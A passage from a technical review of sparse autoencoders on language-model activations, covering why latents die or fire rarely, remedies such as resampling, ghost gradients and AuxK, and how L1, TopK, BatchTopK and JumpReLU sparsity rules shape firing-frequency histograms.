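A reader who commented on Nanda's post proposed that the rare latents were on their way to dying and had not got there yet. The argument starts from the gradient, which tells training which way to move each weight. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the part of the activation vector that the SAE's other latents leave unexplained. With a decoder direction of length 1, the effect on the loss of raising latent *i*'s activation slightly is

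$$g = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i} = \lambda + 2f_i - 2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training lowers the activation when *g* is positive. The first term, the L1 penalty, always pushes the activation down. The last term pushes it up if the decoder direction points toward something the autoencoder has not yet reconstructed. If the decoder direction is useless, $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ averages about zero, so each firing, on average, pushes the latent toward silence.

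The push only comes when the latent fires, because on all other tokens ReLU outputs zero and passes no gradient back to the latent's weights. As the latent fires less often, the pushes become rarer too.

A simple model shows how much this slows the process. Suppose that each firing lowers a latent's frequency by a small fraction ε. A latent that starts at frequency $p_0$ then has, after N tokens, a frequency of

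$$p(N) = \frac{p_0}{1+\varepsilon p_0 N} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon N}$$

The approximation holds once N is large, and it doesn't depend on the starting frequency. If ε is 0.1%, which puts the result near the observed peak, and N is 8 billion tokens, the length of Bricken and colleagues' training, a latent that starts out firing on 1 in 1,000 tokens ends at about 1 in 8.0 million. One that starts at 1 in 100,000 ends at about 1 in 8.1 million. Useless latents would therefore end up at nearly the same frequency, which would explain why the histogram has a second hump rather than a wide spread. Another tenfold fall would take about 72 billion more tokens.

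This is only a sketch, since real optimisers don't lower a frequency by a fixed fraction per firing. But it illustrates the commenter's main point, that a frequency of 1 in 10 million would reflect how long the SAE had trained, not how often anything occurs in the text. The sketch also fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that longer training kills more of these latents.

### Why two seeds give the same direction

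Slow death explains why the decoder directions are scattered, since there is no reason to expect them to align if they never became useful during training. Slow death alone doesn't explain why the latents share an encoder direction.

The commenter's answer was that training pushes every dying latent toward an encoder direction that keeps it silent on almost all activation vectors. The best such direction depends on the language model's activations and not on the SAE's random seed, so SAEs trained with different seeds should converge on it. The direction also need not mean anything, because it results from training the latent to stay silent, not from the inputs on which the latent still fires. If there are several good directions, ruling one out would move the latents to another, as happened in Nanda's experiment. MLP activations probably allow many such directions, because they are never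 far below zero, so a latent with negative encoder weights on any set of neurons will seldom fire.

A few months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) identified the direction more precisely. The rare latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Interpretable latents put similar weight on those neurons but also put a lot of weight on others.

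The explanation depends on a detail of the SAE's design. Before encoding, it subtracts the constant vector $\mathbf{c}$ that it later adds back to the reconstruction. On the weakly active neurons, what remains is nearly the same nonzero value for every token. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, each firing changes the latent's encoder by

$$\Delta\mathbf{w}_i = -\eta g\,(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c}), \qquad \Delta b_i = -\eta g$$

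The vector $\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c}$ has a part $\mathbf{u}$ that is the same on every token. While *g* is positive, every firing moves the encoder a little further along $-\mathbf{u}$. The weights on other neurons shrink toward zero, because each firing pushes down the weights that caused it. After enough firings, the encoder points mostly along $-\mathbf{u}$, whatever direction it started in. Every dying latent therefore ends up with the same direction, even across seeds, as long as the language model and $\mathbf{c}$ are about the same.

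Each firing lowers the latent's input on later tokens by $\eta g$ through the bias and by a further $\eta g\|\mathbf{u}\|^2$ through the weights, which act as a second negative bias. This could explain why the rare latents in Nanda's SAE did not have more negative biases than the others, which the commenter had found odd. If $\|\mathbf{u}\|$ is much larger than 1, the weights cause most of the drop in input.

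The language model's activations determine where the cluster points, but the L1 penalty drives latents there, so the cluster's recurrence across seeds doesn't show that the model uses that direction. Anthropic concluded that the cluster seems to exist only because the penalty silences some latents before their decoder directions have become useful.

This account is probably right in outline, though Anthropic published it as an informal note and asked readers to treat it as preliminary. It is in some tension with Nanda's finding that the shared direction was spread over many neurons, since Anthropic's involved only a few. The two groups studied different models, and more GELU neurons may be weakly active because they output small negative values for many inputs.

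In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found a similar mechanism at the start of training. If activations have a large constant part, latents whose random initial encoders point away from it never fire. In Anthropic's account, by contrast, training gradually turns the encoder away from the constant part.

### The upward drift

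One of Nanda's observations does not fit. Every 120 million tokens, Nanda reset all latents that fired on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens. For most of the run, the rare latents stayed below that cutoff and kept being reset. After about 1.6 billion tokens, around the thirteenth reset, they began to fire more often and passed the cutoff, so they were no longer reset. By 2 billion tokens, most were near their final frequencies of 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 10,000. They still formed a separate hump in the distribution, which was still shifting toward higher frequencies.

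If the latents were dying, their frequencies should have kept falling. In the simple model above, with the same ε, a latent left alone for the last 400 million tokens would have fallen to about 1 in 400,000. A different ε would change that number, but no positive ε would make the frequency rise.

One possible cause is a slight shift in the vector $\mathbf{c}$ late in training, which would have changed the constant part of the latents' input. Because thousands of these latents share an encoder direction, the shift could have moved them all closer to firing without making any of them more useful. But this doesn't explain why the penalty didn't push them back down.

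A bug in Nanda's code may have weakened the penalty. Bricken and colleagues kept every decoder direction at length 1, but Nanda's code did not fully enforce this. The penalty applied only to activations, so a latent with a longer decoder vector could have the same effect on the reconstruction with a smaller activation, and therefore a smaller penalty. Nanda thought the bug might have affected other results, but did not connect it to the drift.

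The commenter proposed testing slow death directly by exempting a random subset of rare latents from the resets and tracking their frequencies through training. Steadily falling frequencies would support slow death. If they levelled off or rose, something else would have to be keeping these latents alive. For now, slow death explains most of what Nanda found in the finished SAE, but not how its cluster moved during training.

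### What became of the cluster

Most later SAEs on larger models, including those of Gao and colleagues, have a single hump in their frequency distribution. Gao and colleagues' sample of 15 million tokens was large enough to reveal a cluster like A/16's, because a latent that fires on 1 in 10 million tokens has about a 78% chance of firing at least once in that sample, if its firings are independent.

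Their result doesn't show that the L1 penalty was the cause, because they changed several things at once. They used TopK instead of a penalty and added a training signal that revives silent latents. They also worked on the residual stream instead of MLP neurons. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) is a useful comparison because its 12 SAEs, with about 25,000 latents each, kept the L1 penalty. In the histograms Bloom describes as healthy, most latents fire at rates between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and dead latents form a separate spike.

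| SAE | Activations | Sparsity | Dead latents | Rare cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, A/1 | MLP neurons, one-layer model | L1 penalty | 4% | 7% of latents |
| Nanda | MLP neurons, one-layer model | L1 penalty | none | about 60% of latents |
| Bloom | residual stream, GPT-2 small | L1 penalty | up to 20% in early layers, almost none from the sixth layer on | none described |
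| Gao and colleagues | residual stream, GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | TopK | 7% in the largest SAE | none seen |

An L1 penalty is therefore not enough to produce a visible cluster. Both SAEs in the table that have one were trained on MLP neurons, which fits an explanation based on weakly active neurons. Nanda later trained SAEs on the MLP output of a two-layer model, instead of on the neurons, and found fairly few ultralow latents, though some were completely dead. The output mixes the neurons and can take either sign, so keeping a latent silent may be harder. But the model had also changed, and that could account for the difference.

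Anthropic also changed how it applied the penalty. A recipe in its Transformer Circuits Thread from April 2024 starts λ at zero and raises it over the first 5% of training, so that latents can become useful before the penalty reaches full strength. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end, as one would expect if an early penalty had been causing latents to die. But a low count of dead latents does not rule out a cluster, since Nanda's SAE had no dead latents and most of its dictionary was in the cluster.

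More recently, Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, but we can't infer from this how many of the latents were almost silent.

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often latents fire and how interpretable they are. One of its most interpretable latents, for a raised half of the diaphragm, fired on 159 of 500,000 tokens. A large cluster of meaningless latents at the frequencies Nanda saw would probably have produced a correlation. But a cluster firing on 1 in 10 million tokens would not have shown up, because about 95% of its latents would never fire in 500,000 tokens.

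Some current definitions of a dead latent would hide such a cluster. The 162 SAEs trained for *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) used a dead-latent threshold of 1 in 10,000. If that is a cutoff on firing frequency, it would count nearly all of Nanda's cluster as dead, along with the interpretable latents at A/16's main peak.

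## Why do some latents never fire at all?

A latent gets a gradient only from tokens on which it fires, so it learns more slowly as it fires less often. If it never fires, it gets no gradient from either the reconstruction error or the sparsity penalty, and its weights stop changing.

A dead latent can still start firing if other parts of the SAE change. The constant vector **c**, which many SAEs subtract before encoding, may move and raise the latent's input above zero. Under TopK, a latent may not fire only because *k* others have larger inputs, and those inputs may shrink.

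### Dead before the first training step

Simon and colleagues trained identical SAEs on different models and found that almost none of the latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure. They traced the difference to activation dimensions whose values are large and nearly constant across inputs.

Let **μ** be the average activation vector and **σ** the vector of standard deviations, one for each dimension. Before training, the biases and **c** are zero, so the input to latent *i* splits into two parts:

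$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The first part is the same on every token, and the second depends on the token. Their relative size depends on

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|}{\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|}$$

Suppose one dimension is always near 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a random weight of −0.01 on that dimension gets about −10 from it on every token and never fires, while one with a weight of +0.01 gets about +10 and always fires.

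Simon and colleagues distinguish two ways a latent can die. In death by ReLU, the constant part of the latent's input is so negative that no token raises the input above zero. In death by TopK, the input is sometimes positive but never among the *k* largest.

Because the initial encoder directions are random, the constant parts of different latents follow a bell curve whose width is proportional to ‖**μ**‖. The varying part has a spread proportional to ‖**σ**‖, and over N tokens its largest value is about *C* standard deviations, where *C* is 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. The predicted shares of dead latents at the start of training are then

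$$P(\text{input never above zero}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/F)$ is the threshold a latent must exceed to be among the top *k* of *F*. The second formula includes latents that are dead because of the ReLU, and is accurate only when γ is above about 3. The table applies both formulas with *k* = 64.

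| γ | Input never above zero | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 | Never in the top 64 of 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% | 99.8% |
| no upper limit | 50% | 99.2% | 99.95% |

Dictionary width doesn't affect whether ReLU keeps a latent from ever firing, but under TopK, a wider dictionary has more latents while the number that can be active at once stays the same. At γ = 1, ReLU would keep only about 1 latent in 100,000 from ever firing.

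Simon and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations with 100 dimensions, using SAEs 10 to 100 times as wide as the input and values of *k* from 5 to 100. The share of dead latents rose with γ in every combination. When they held the mean fixed and varied the spread, the results fell on the same curves, so the share depends on the ratio between the two.

Across 454 layers of real models, γ had a rank correlation with the initial death rate of 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. Only 87 of those layers belong to language models, so the correlations mostly describe models of proteins, genomes and images. The ReLU formula predicts too many deaths in some layers because real activations have occasional extreme values, which make some latents fire that the formula counts as dead.

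### Which latents recover

Many of these latents revive during training. In synthetic data with γ at 20, latents that were dead by TopK revived within about 200,000 steps, even when Simon and colleagues froze **c**. The latents that always fire first grow to reconstruct the mean and then shrink, so the others need smaller activations to be selected by TopK. But some live latents shrink so far that they stop firing. At γ = 20, new deaths by ReLU offset about half of the revivals.

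Latents that were dead by ReLU recovered only as **c** moved toward the mean, and none recovered when **c** was frozen. When γ was 5 or less, **c** covered about 99% of the distance to the mean within 200,000 steps. When γ was 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead. The live latents learn the mean faster than **c** does, which leaves little error to push **c** further.

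The remedy is to start **c** at the centre of the activations. On AlphaFold3, this reduced the initial share of dead latents from 98% to under 5%. It changed little on GPT-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia models, because few latents were dead to begin with.

The choice of centre can greatly affect how many latents are dead, though. In one layer of ModernBERT, a language model that encodes text, 55% of latents were dead at the start without centring. Subtracting the ordinary mean raised this to 89%, because a few tokens with enormous activations pulled the mean away from where most tokens lie. Subtracting the geometric median, which such tokens barely affect, left none dead.

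Latents that fire at the start of training can also stop firing later. In a centred SAE on an image model, a strong L1 penalty caused this in about 80% of latents. High learning rates can have the same effect. So can the Adam optimiser, which scales each update using a running record of past gradients. That record becomes outdated while a latent is inactive, so if the latent fires again, one oversized update can permanently stop it from firing.

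Constant outliers therefore explain little of why latents die in the SAEs that Simon and colleagues trained on language models, at least with 8,192 latents. Two other papers from 2026 study language models whose SAEs have many more dead latents.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens, often the first in a text, have huge values in a few dimensions. Although most tokens lack them, these massive activations are so large that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer can lie along a single direction, the first principal component.

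In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with *k* = 64 on ordinary activations and on activations with that component removed, adding it back after reconstruction. Removing it increased the number of alive latents in all nine models for which they report it. The count rose from 2,962 to 3,070 out of 3,072 on GPT-2, from 9,795 to 11,996 out of 16,384 on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5,098 to 7,638 out of 14,336 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

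These counts are not comparable with those from a ten-million-token test. Under Delisle and Tan's standard cutoff, a latent is alive if it fires on at least about 1 token in 1,065. The mean frequency in the Llama SAE is 1 in 256, so a latent that fires a quarter as often as the average is near the cutoff. Many of the latents below the cutoff may be working normally on rare features. The experiment shows that more latents fire on at least 1 token in 1,000 when the dominant direction is removed, which may or may not mean that dead latents revived.

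Competition for the 64 active slots on each token probably explains part of the increase. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen SAEs had decoder directions partly aligned with the dominant direction. On ordinary tokens, about 27 of the 64 were partly aligned with it in Qwen's SAE, compared with about 3 in GPT-2's. That left roughly 37 firings per ordinary token for all of the other latents in Qwen's SAE, which is consistent with the large increase in that SAE.

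The centring may also have contributed. Delisle and Tan subtracted the ordinary mean, which massive activations can shift, as in ModernBERT. If that happened, removing the dominant direction would also remove an offset that the centring had introduced. For GPT-2, however, Simon and colleagues found that the mean and the geometric median nearly agree.

The TopK formula describes the first training step, and later training can reverse the effect of *k* on how many latents are dead. By the formula, a larger *k* should leave fewer latents dead, because a latent needs a lower activation to fire. But in a separate set of GPT-2 SAEs, raising *k* from 32 to 128 reduced the number of alive latents from 2,977 to 2,639.

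### Correlated directions

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute latents that never fire to similarity between decoder directions. With an L1 penalty, a slight change in a vector can make its best sparse description jump from one set of latents to another, especially when the directions are similar. A single-layer encoder can't follow these jumps, so it never learns when some latents should fire.

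One study changed the penalty so that each latent has its own L1 weight, which depends on its recent average activation, and added a second term that penalises squared activations. It compared this with TopK, using no method of reviving dead latents in either. On synthetic data with nearly parallel directions and about 16 active latents, 98% of latents died with TopK, compared with 41% under the new penalty. When the directions were independent, few or no latents died with either method.

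The results on language models were less one-sided. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Model and width | Target L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, new penalty | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 4,096 | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 70M, 4,096 | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
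| Pythia 70M, 4,096 | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The shares of dead latents for TopK on Llama are close to the 90% that Gao and colleagues found in the worst case without their remedies. The comparison therefore shows that the new penalty keeps more latents alive than an untreated TopK SAE does, but not that it has an advantage over TopK as researchers normally train it. Reconstruction is also worse with the new penalty in every row.

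It is also unclear why the penalty works. Chaudhry and colleagues partly credit a heavier penalty on very active latents, but in their formula a latent's weight falls as its average activation rises. The squared term is a likelier cause. The sum of squares for two latents that each have activation *a*/2 is half that for one latent with activation *a*, so this term is smaller when the same total activation is spread across more latents.

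They suggest that many of the latents still dead on Llama are so specialised that training was too short to activate them. Training lasted about 400 million tokens, so a feature that occurs on 1 in 10 million tokens would appear about 40 times. For short training to be the main cause of the dead latents, around half of the dictionary would have to correspond to features about that rare or rarer. In the illustrative log-normal above, which has the same width and an L0 of 32, only about 1% of latents are that rare. Short training may account for some of the deaths, but probably not most.

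### What the remedies do to the histogram

Most SAE training includes some way of preventing or reversing death, and each leaves a different mark on the firing frequencies.

Bricken and colleagues' resampling, from 2023, replaces dead latents at four points in training. It has these steps:

1. Find every latent that has been silent for the last 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million tokens.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs, and draw one input for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of the loss.
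3. Set the latent's decoder direction to that input, scaled to length 1.
4. Set its encoder to the same direction, at a fifth of the average length of the live encoders, and its bias to zero.
5. Clear the optimiser's record for those weights.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) uses a variant that draws inputs uniformly and points each dead latent at the part of an input that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

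Resampling revives dead latents all at once at each reset and has no effect between resets. Latents that die after the last reset stay dead. Resampling also skips any latent that fires even once within the window, which is how the cluster of almost silent latents survived.

Ghost gradients, which Jermyn and Templeton introduced at Anthropic in 2024, act continuously. The method computes a reconstruction from the dead latents and sends its gradient back to them as if they had fired. According to Simon and colleagues, the size of this gradient depends on the exponential of the latent's input, which is 0.37 at an input of −1 but 0.00005 at −10. The method should therefore revive latents whose inputs are just below zero and do almost nothing for those with far lower inputs. In their experiments, it partly helped with deaths from a strong L1 penalty but not with deaths from a large mean.

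AuxK is the extra training signal that Gao and colleagues give to latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens. It takes what the SAE failed to reconstruct, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and trains these dead latents to predict it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|^2$$

The vector $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is a reconstruction that uses only the dead latents with the largest inputs, and α is a small weight (1/32 in Simon and colleagues' version).

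AuxK can greatly reduce the number of dead latents. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies SAEs to vectors that represent whole medical texts. In a 9,216-latent SAE, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from 29% to 0.4% with 64 active latents, and from 14% to 2% with 128.

But AuxK also applies ReLU, so a latent with a negative input gets no gradient from it. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly prevents new deaths. Some latents are dead only because TopK doesn't select them, and AuxK keeps their inputs from falling below zero as the others shrink. This helped when γ was between 10 and 20. At 30 or more, AuxK helped little, because most of the dead latents had negative inputs from the start.

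Gao and colleagues' other remedy applies only at initialisation. They set each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction, so that the latent initially detects the same thing it adds to the reconstruction. Its first firings are then likely to reduce the error, which makes training more likely to keep it active. Delisle and Tan used this initialisation without AuxK, and 96% of their GPT-2 latents passed even their strict test, so it may be nearly enough on its own for a narrow dictionary.

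In a third method, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) choose the initial encoder biases so that every latent fires at a target rate. All the frequencies then start near one value, so any spread in the final histogram must develop during training.

### A left edge set by the training rule

AuxK can act on any latent that has not fired in the last $10^7$ tokens, whether the latent is useless or has learned something very rare. By the same formula used for missed latents in a finite sample, a latent that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens meets this condition for about $e^{-10^7 p}$ of training.

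| Firing frequency | Share of training in which the latent counts as dead |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 90% |

AuxK almost never updates the first of these latents. It can update the last one 90% of the time, and during that time, whenever the latent's input is positive and large enough, AuxK trains it to reconstruct whatever the SAE is currently missing. Even if the latent had correctly learned a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens, it would probably drift toward something more common. The histogram should therefore contain few latents with firing rates below about 1 in 10 million, whether or not the model has rarer features.

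The position of that edge depends on the window length, which the researcher chooses. Simon and colleagues used a window of 256,000 examples, which would put the edge near 1 in 256,000, about 39 times as high as with a 10-million-token window. A simple test would be to train the same SAE with several windows and check whether the edge moves with the window, as it should if AuxK causes it.

In *SynthSAEBench*, some SAEs still had many apparently dead latents at an L0 of 15 despite an auxiliary loss of this kind. These latents did fire, but far less often than once per window. The paper concludes that training had settled into a poor solution that the extra loss couldn't undo.

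### Did the features run out?

In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the dead share rises steeply with width.

| Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| about 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| about 34 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The model had enough features to use the middle SAE's dead latents, so a shortage of features doesn't explain why they never fired. In the table, about 1.5 million of the middle SAE's latents were dead, while 12 million latents fired in the widest SAE trained on the same model. Some of those 12 million may represent narrower versions of the same features, since wider dictionaries often split one latent into several. But the middle SAE's dead latents could have represented narrower features too.

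Training is a more likely cause. Gao and colleagues used AuxK and matched initial directions to keep 93% of 16 million latents alive on GPT-4, or about 15 million. This shows that a dictionary with more than 12 million latents need not lose most of them, though Claude 3 Sonnet is a different model and might not support as many live latents.

Each latent also gets less training in a wider SAE. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train an SAE to convergence on GPT-4 grows roughly as the width to the power 0.65. By that scaling, an SAE 32 times as wide, which is how the widest Claude SAE compares with the narrowest, would train on about 9.5 times as many tokens. If the number of latents active per token stayed the same, the average latent would fire about 30% as many times during training.

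The widest Claude SAE has no wider one to compare it with. It still lacked latents for some concepts that the model has learned, so at least some of its 22 million dead latents could have represented those concepts, but we can't tell how many from the share of latents that are dead.

A low share of dead latents doesn't prove that the live ones represent real features. AuxK trains latents on the error left after reconstruction, and Gao and colleagues suspect that some of this error is noise without structure. Chaudhry and colleagues' SAEs on Llama had more live latents than TopK SAEs but much worse reconstructions. Checking what the revived latents represent gives better evidence. On the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured only 73. In that case, the dead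 latents had left real features unrepresented. A similar test on a language model would count how many known concepts an SAE captures before and after its dead latents are revived.

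## How does the way sparsity is enforced change the distribution?

Most SAEs keep latents at zero with an L1 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU. The sum rule implies that two SAEs with the same width and L0 have the same mean firing frequency, whichever of these methods they use. But the methods can distribute those firings differently among the latents because they restrict firing in different ways.

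### What a firing costs

Suppose a latent's decoder direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to those of the other active latents, and an activation vector extends a distance $a$ along it. If the latent's activation is $f$, the squared error along this direction is $(a-f)^2$, which equals $a^2$ when the latent doesn't fire.

With an L1 penalty, the latent's share of the loss is

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

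This is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if *a* is below λ/2. The latent therefore fires whenever *a* exceeds λ/2, and its activation is then λ/2 too small, an error that researchers call shrinkage. Over a whole text, the latent adds $\lambda p_i m_i$ to the loss, where $p_i$ is its firing frequency and $m_i$ its average activation when it fires. A latent can therefore fire often and still add little to the loss if its activations are weak. The penalty is also the same for one latent with an activation of 10 as for ten latents with activations of 1, so it does little to limit the number of weak firings.

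TopK has no penalty. If $z_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_i$ is the latent's input, then

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest inputs on this token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under TopK, the input a latent needs to fire varies from token to token. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK amounts to applying a separate sparsity penalty to each token. The penalty is low on tokens with little to represent, so latents with weak inputs fill the *k* places there but are left out on tokens with more to represent. This should favour broad latents whose inputs are slightly positive on most text, since they can fill the spare places on simple tokens. The penalty for firing also does not increase with the size of the activation or with how often the latent already fires.

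TopK also compares inputs across latents, so rescaling a latent can make it more likely to be among the *k* largest even if the reconstruction stays the same. To prevent this, He and colleagues include the decoder vector's length in the ranking.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch. For a batch of *n* tokens, the SAE keeps the $nk$ largest inputs, wherever they occur:

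$$f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) = \begin{cases} z_{t,i} & \text{if } z_{t,i} \text{ is among the } nk \text{ largest inputs in the batch}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With 4,096 tokens in each batch, a *k* of 32 kept 131,072 activations per batch. The same cutoff applied to every token in the batch, so some tokens had only one active latent and others had more than 80. The lowest counts were mostly on the marker that begins each text, where TopK would have activated *k* latents, as it does on every token.

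If this rule were kept after training, a token's active latents would depend on which other tokens were in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it with a fixed threshold, calculated by taking the smallest activation kept in each batch and averaging over many batches. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same procedure. Because all latents share this threshold, a latent whose activations are usually small may not fire on many tokens where its feature is present.

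JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, $\theta_i$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0\right]$$

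Here $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$ is the number of latents active on the token. Each firing adds λ to the loss, however large the activation. In the simple case of perpendicular directions, a latent should fire when $a^2$ exceeds λ, so every threshold would be √λ.

Real thresholds differ because inputs are imperfect signals. A slight change in a threshold usually changes nothing on a given token, which leaves ordinary training without a gradient. The average loss does change smoothly, though, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its gradient:

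$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\;\big|\;z_i=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,\rho_i(\theta_i)$$

The expectation measures how much the latent's borderline firings reduce reconstruction error, and $\rho_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of its inputs at the threshold. The threshold settles where this reduction equals λ. If a latent's borderline inputs are often false positives, firing on them reduces the error less, and its threshold ends up higher. The density affects how fast the threshold moves but not where it settles, so the penalty per firing is the same for rare and common latents, although the thresholds of rare latents may take longer to adjust.

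Averaged over the tokens in a text, latent $i$ adds $\lambda p_i$ to the loss, where $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. A latent that fires on half of all tokens therefore adds as much to the loss as 500 latents that each fire on 1 in 1,000.

### The same inputs under four rules

Suppose four latents have these inputs on four tokens.

| Token | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Latent D |
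|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

TopK with *k* = 1 keeps the largest input in each row: A on token 1, B on token 2, C on token 3 and A on token 4. BatchTopK with the same *k* keeps the four largest inputs in the table (9, 8, 7 and 6). Three of them are on token 2 and one is on token 3, so tokens 1 and 4 have no active latents.

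For JumpReLU, suppose earlier training has set the thresholds at 5.5 for A, 5 for B, 7.5 for C and 2 for D. Each latent then fires once. D fires on an input of 3 because weak inputs to D are reliable, but C does not fire on its input of 7.

An L1 penalty with λ = 2 lowers every positive input by 1, if the decoder directions are perpendicular. All eight positive inputs survive.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | L0 |
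|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 2 | 100% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| TopK, *k* = 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 1 |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| JumpReLU | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |

Latent A's firing frequency ranges from 25% to 100% on identical inputs, and D is dead under two of the four rules.

Raising λ to 10 would lower the L0 under the L1 penalty to 1. The same four firings would survive as under BatchTopK, but each activation would be 5 too small, so their total would be 10 instead of 30. With perpendicular directions, then, an L1 penalty and BatchTopK select the same firings at equal L0. In a real SAE, the directions overlap and each rule also changes what the latents learn, so measurements are needed to find out which rule gives the more uneven histogram.

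### Histograms at similar L0

In June 2024, Anthropic counted the latents that fire frequently in SAEs with an L1 penalty, in TopK SAEs and in Gated SAEs. A Gated SAE computes which latents fire separately from how strongly they fire. This reduces shrinkage, but training still uses an L1 penalty.

| SAE | L0 | Latents above 1 in 100 | Latents above 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 38 | 13 | 360 |
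| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

The two TopK runs show why runs should be compared at the same L0. The run with *k* = 50 has almost five times as many latents with firing rates above 1 in 100 as the run with *k* = 20. Interpolating between the *k* = 20 run's two counts gives about 260 latents above that cutoff if every latent in that run fired 2.5 times as often. The higher L0 is therefore enough to account for the difference.

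Interpolating between the two TopK runs to an L0 of 37 gives about 5,700 latents with firing rates above 1 in 1,000 and about 155 with rates above 1 in 100. Above 1 in 1,000, the TopK count is close to the Gated SAE's, and both are far higher than the L1 SAE's. Above 1 in 100, TopK has roughly 19 times as many latents as the Gated SAE and 12 times as many as the L1 SAE.

Most of the L1 SAE's 38 firings per token must come from latents that fire on less than 1 token in 1,000. Even if its 13 most frequent latents fired on every token and the next 347 fired on 1 token in 100, they would together supply fewer than 17 of those firings. Supplying the other 21 or more would take at least 21,000 of the rarer latents.

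Anthropic called these results preliminary. It had tuned the TopK and Gated SAEs less than the L1 SAE, and had not added the loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents. If more of the TopK latents were dead, the live ones would have had to fire more often to reach the same L0, which would inflate the TopK counts.

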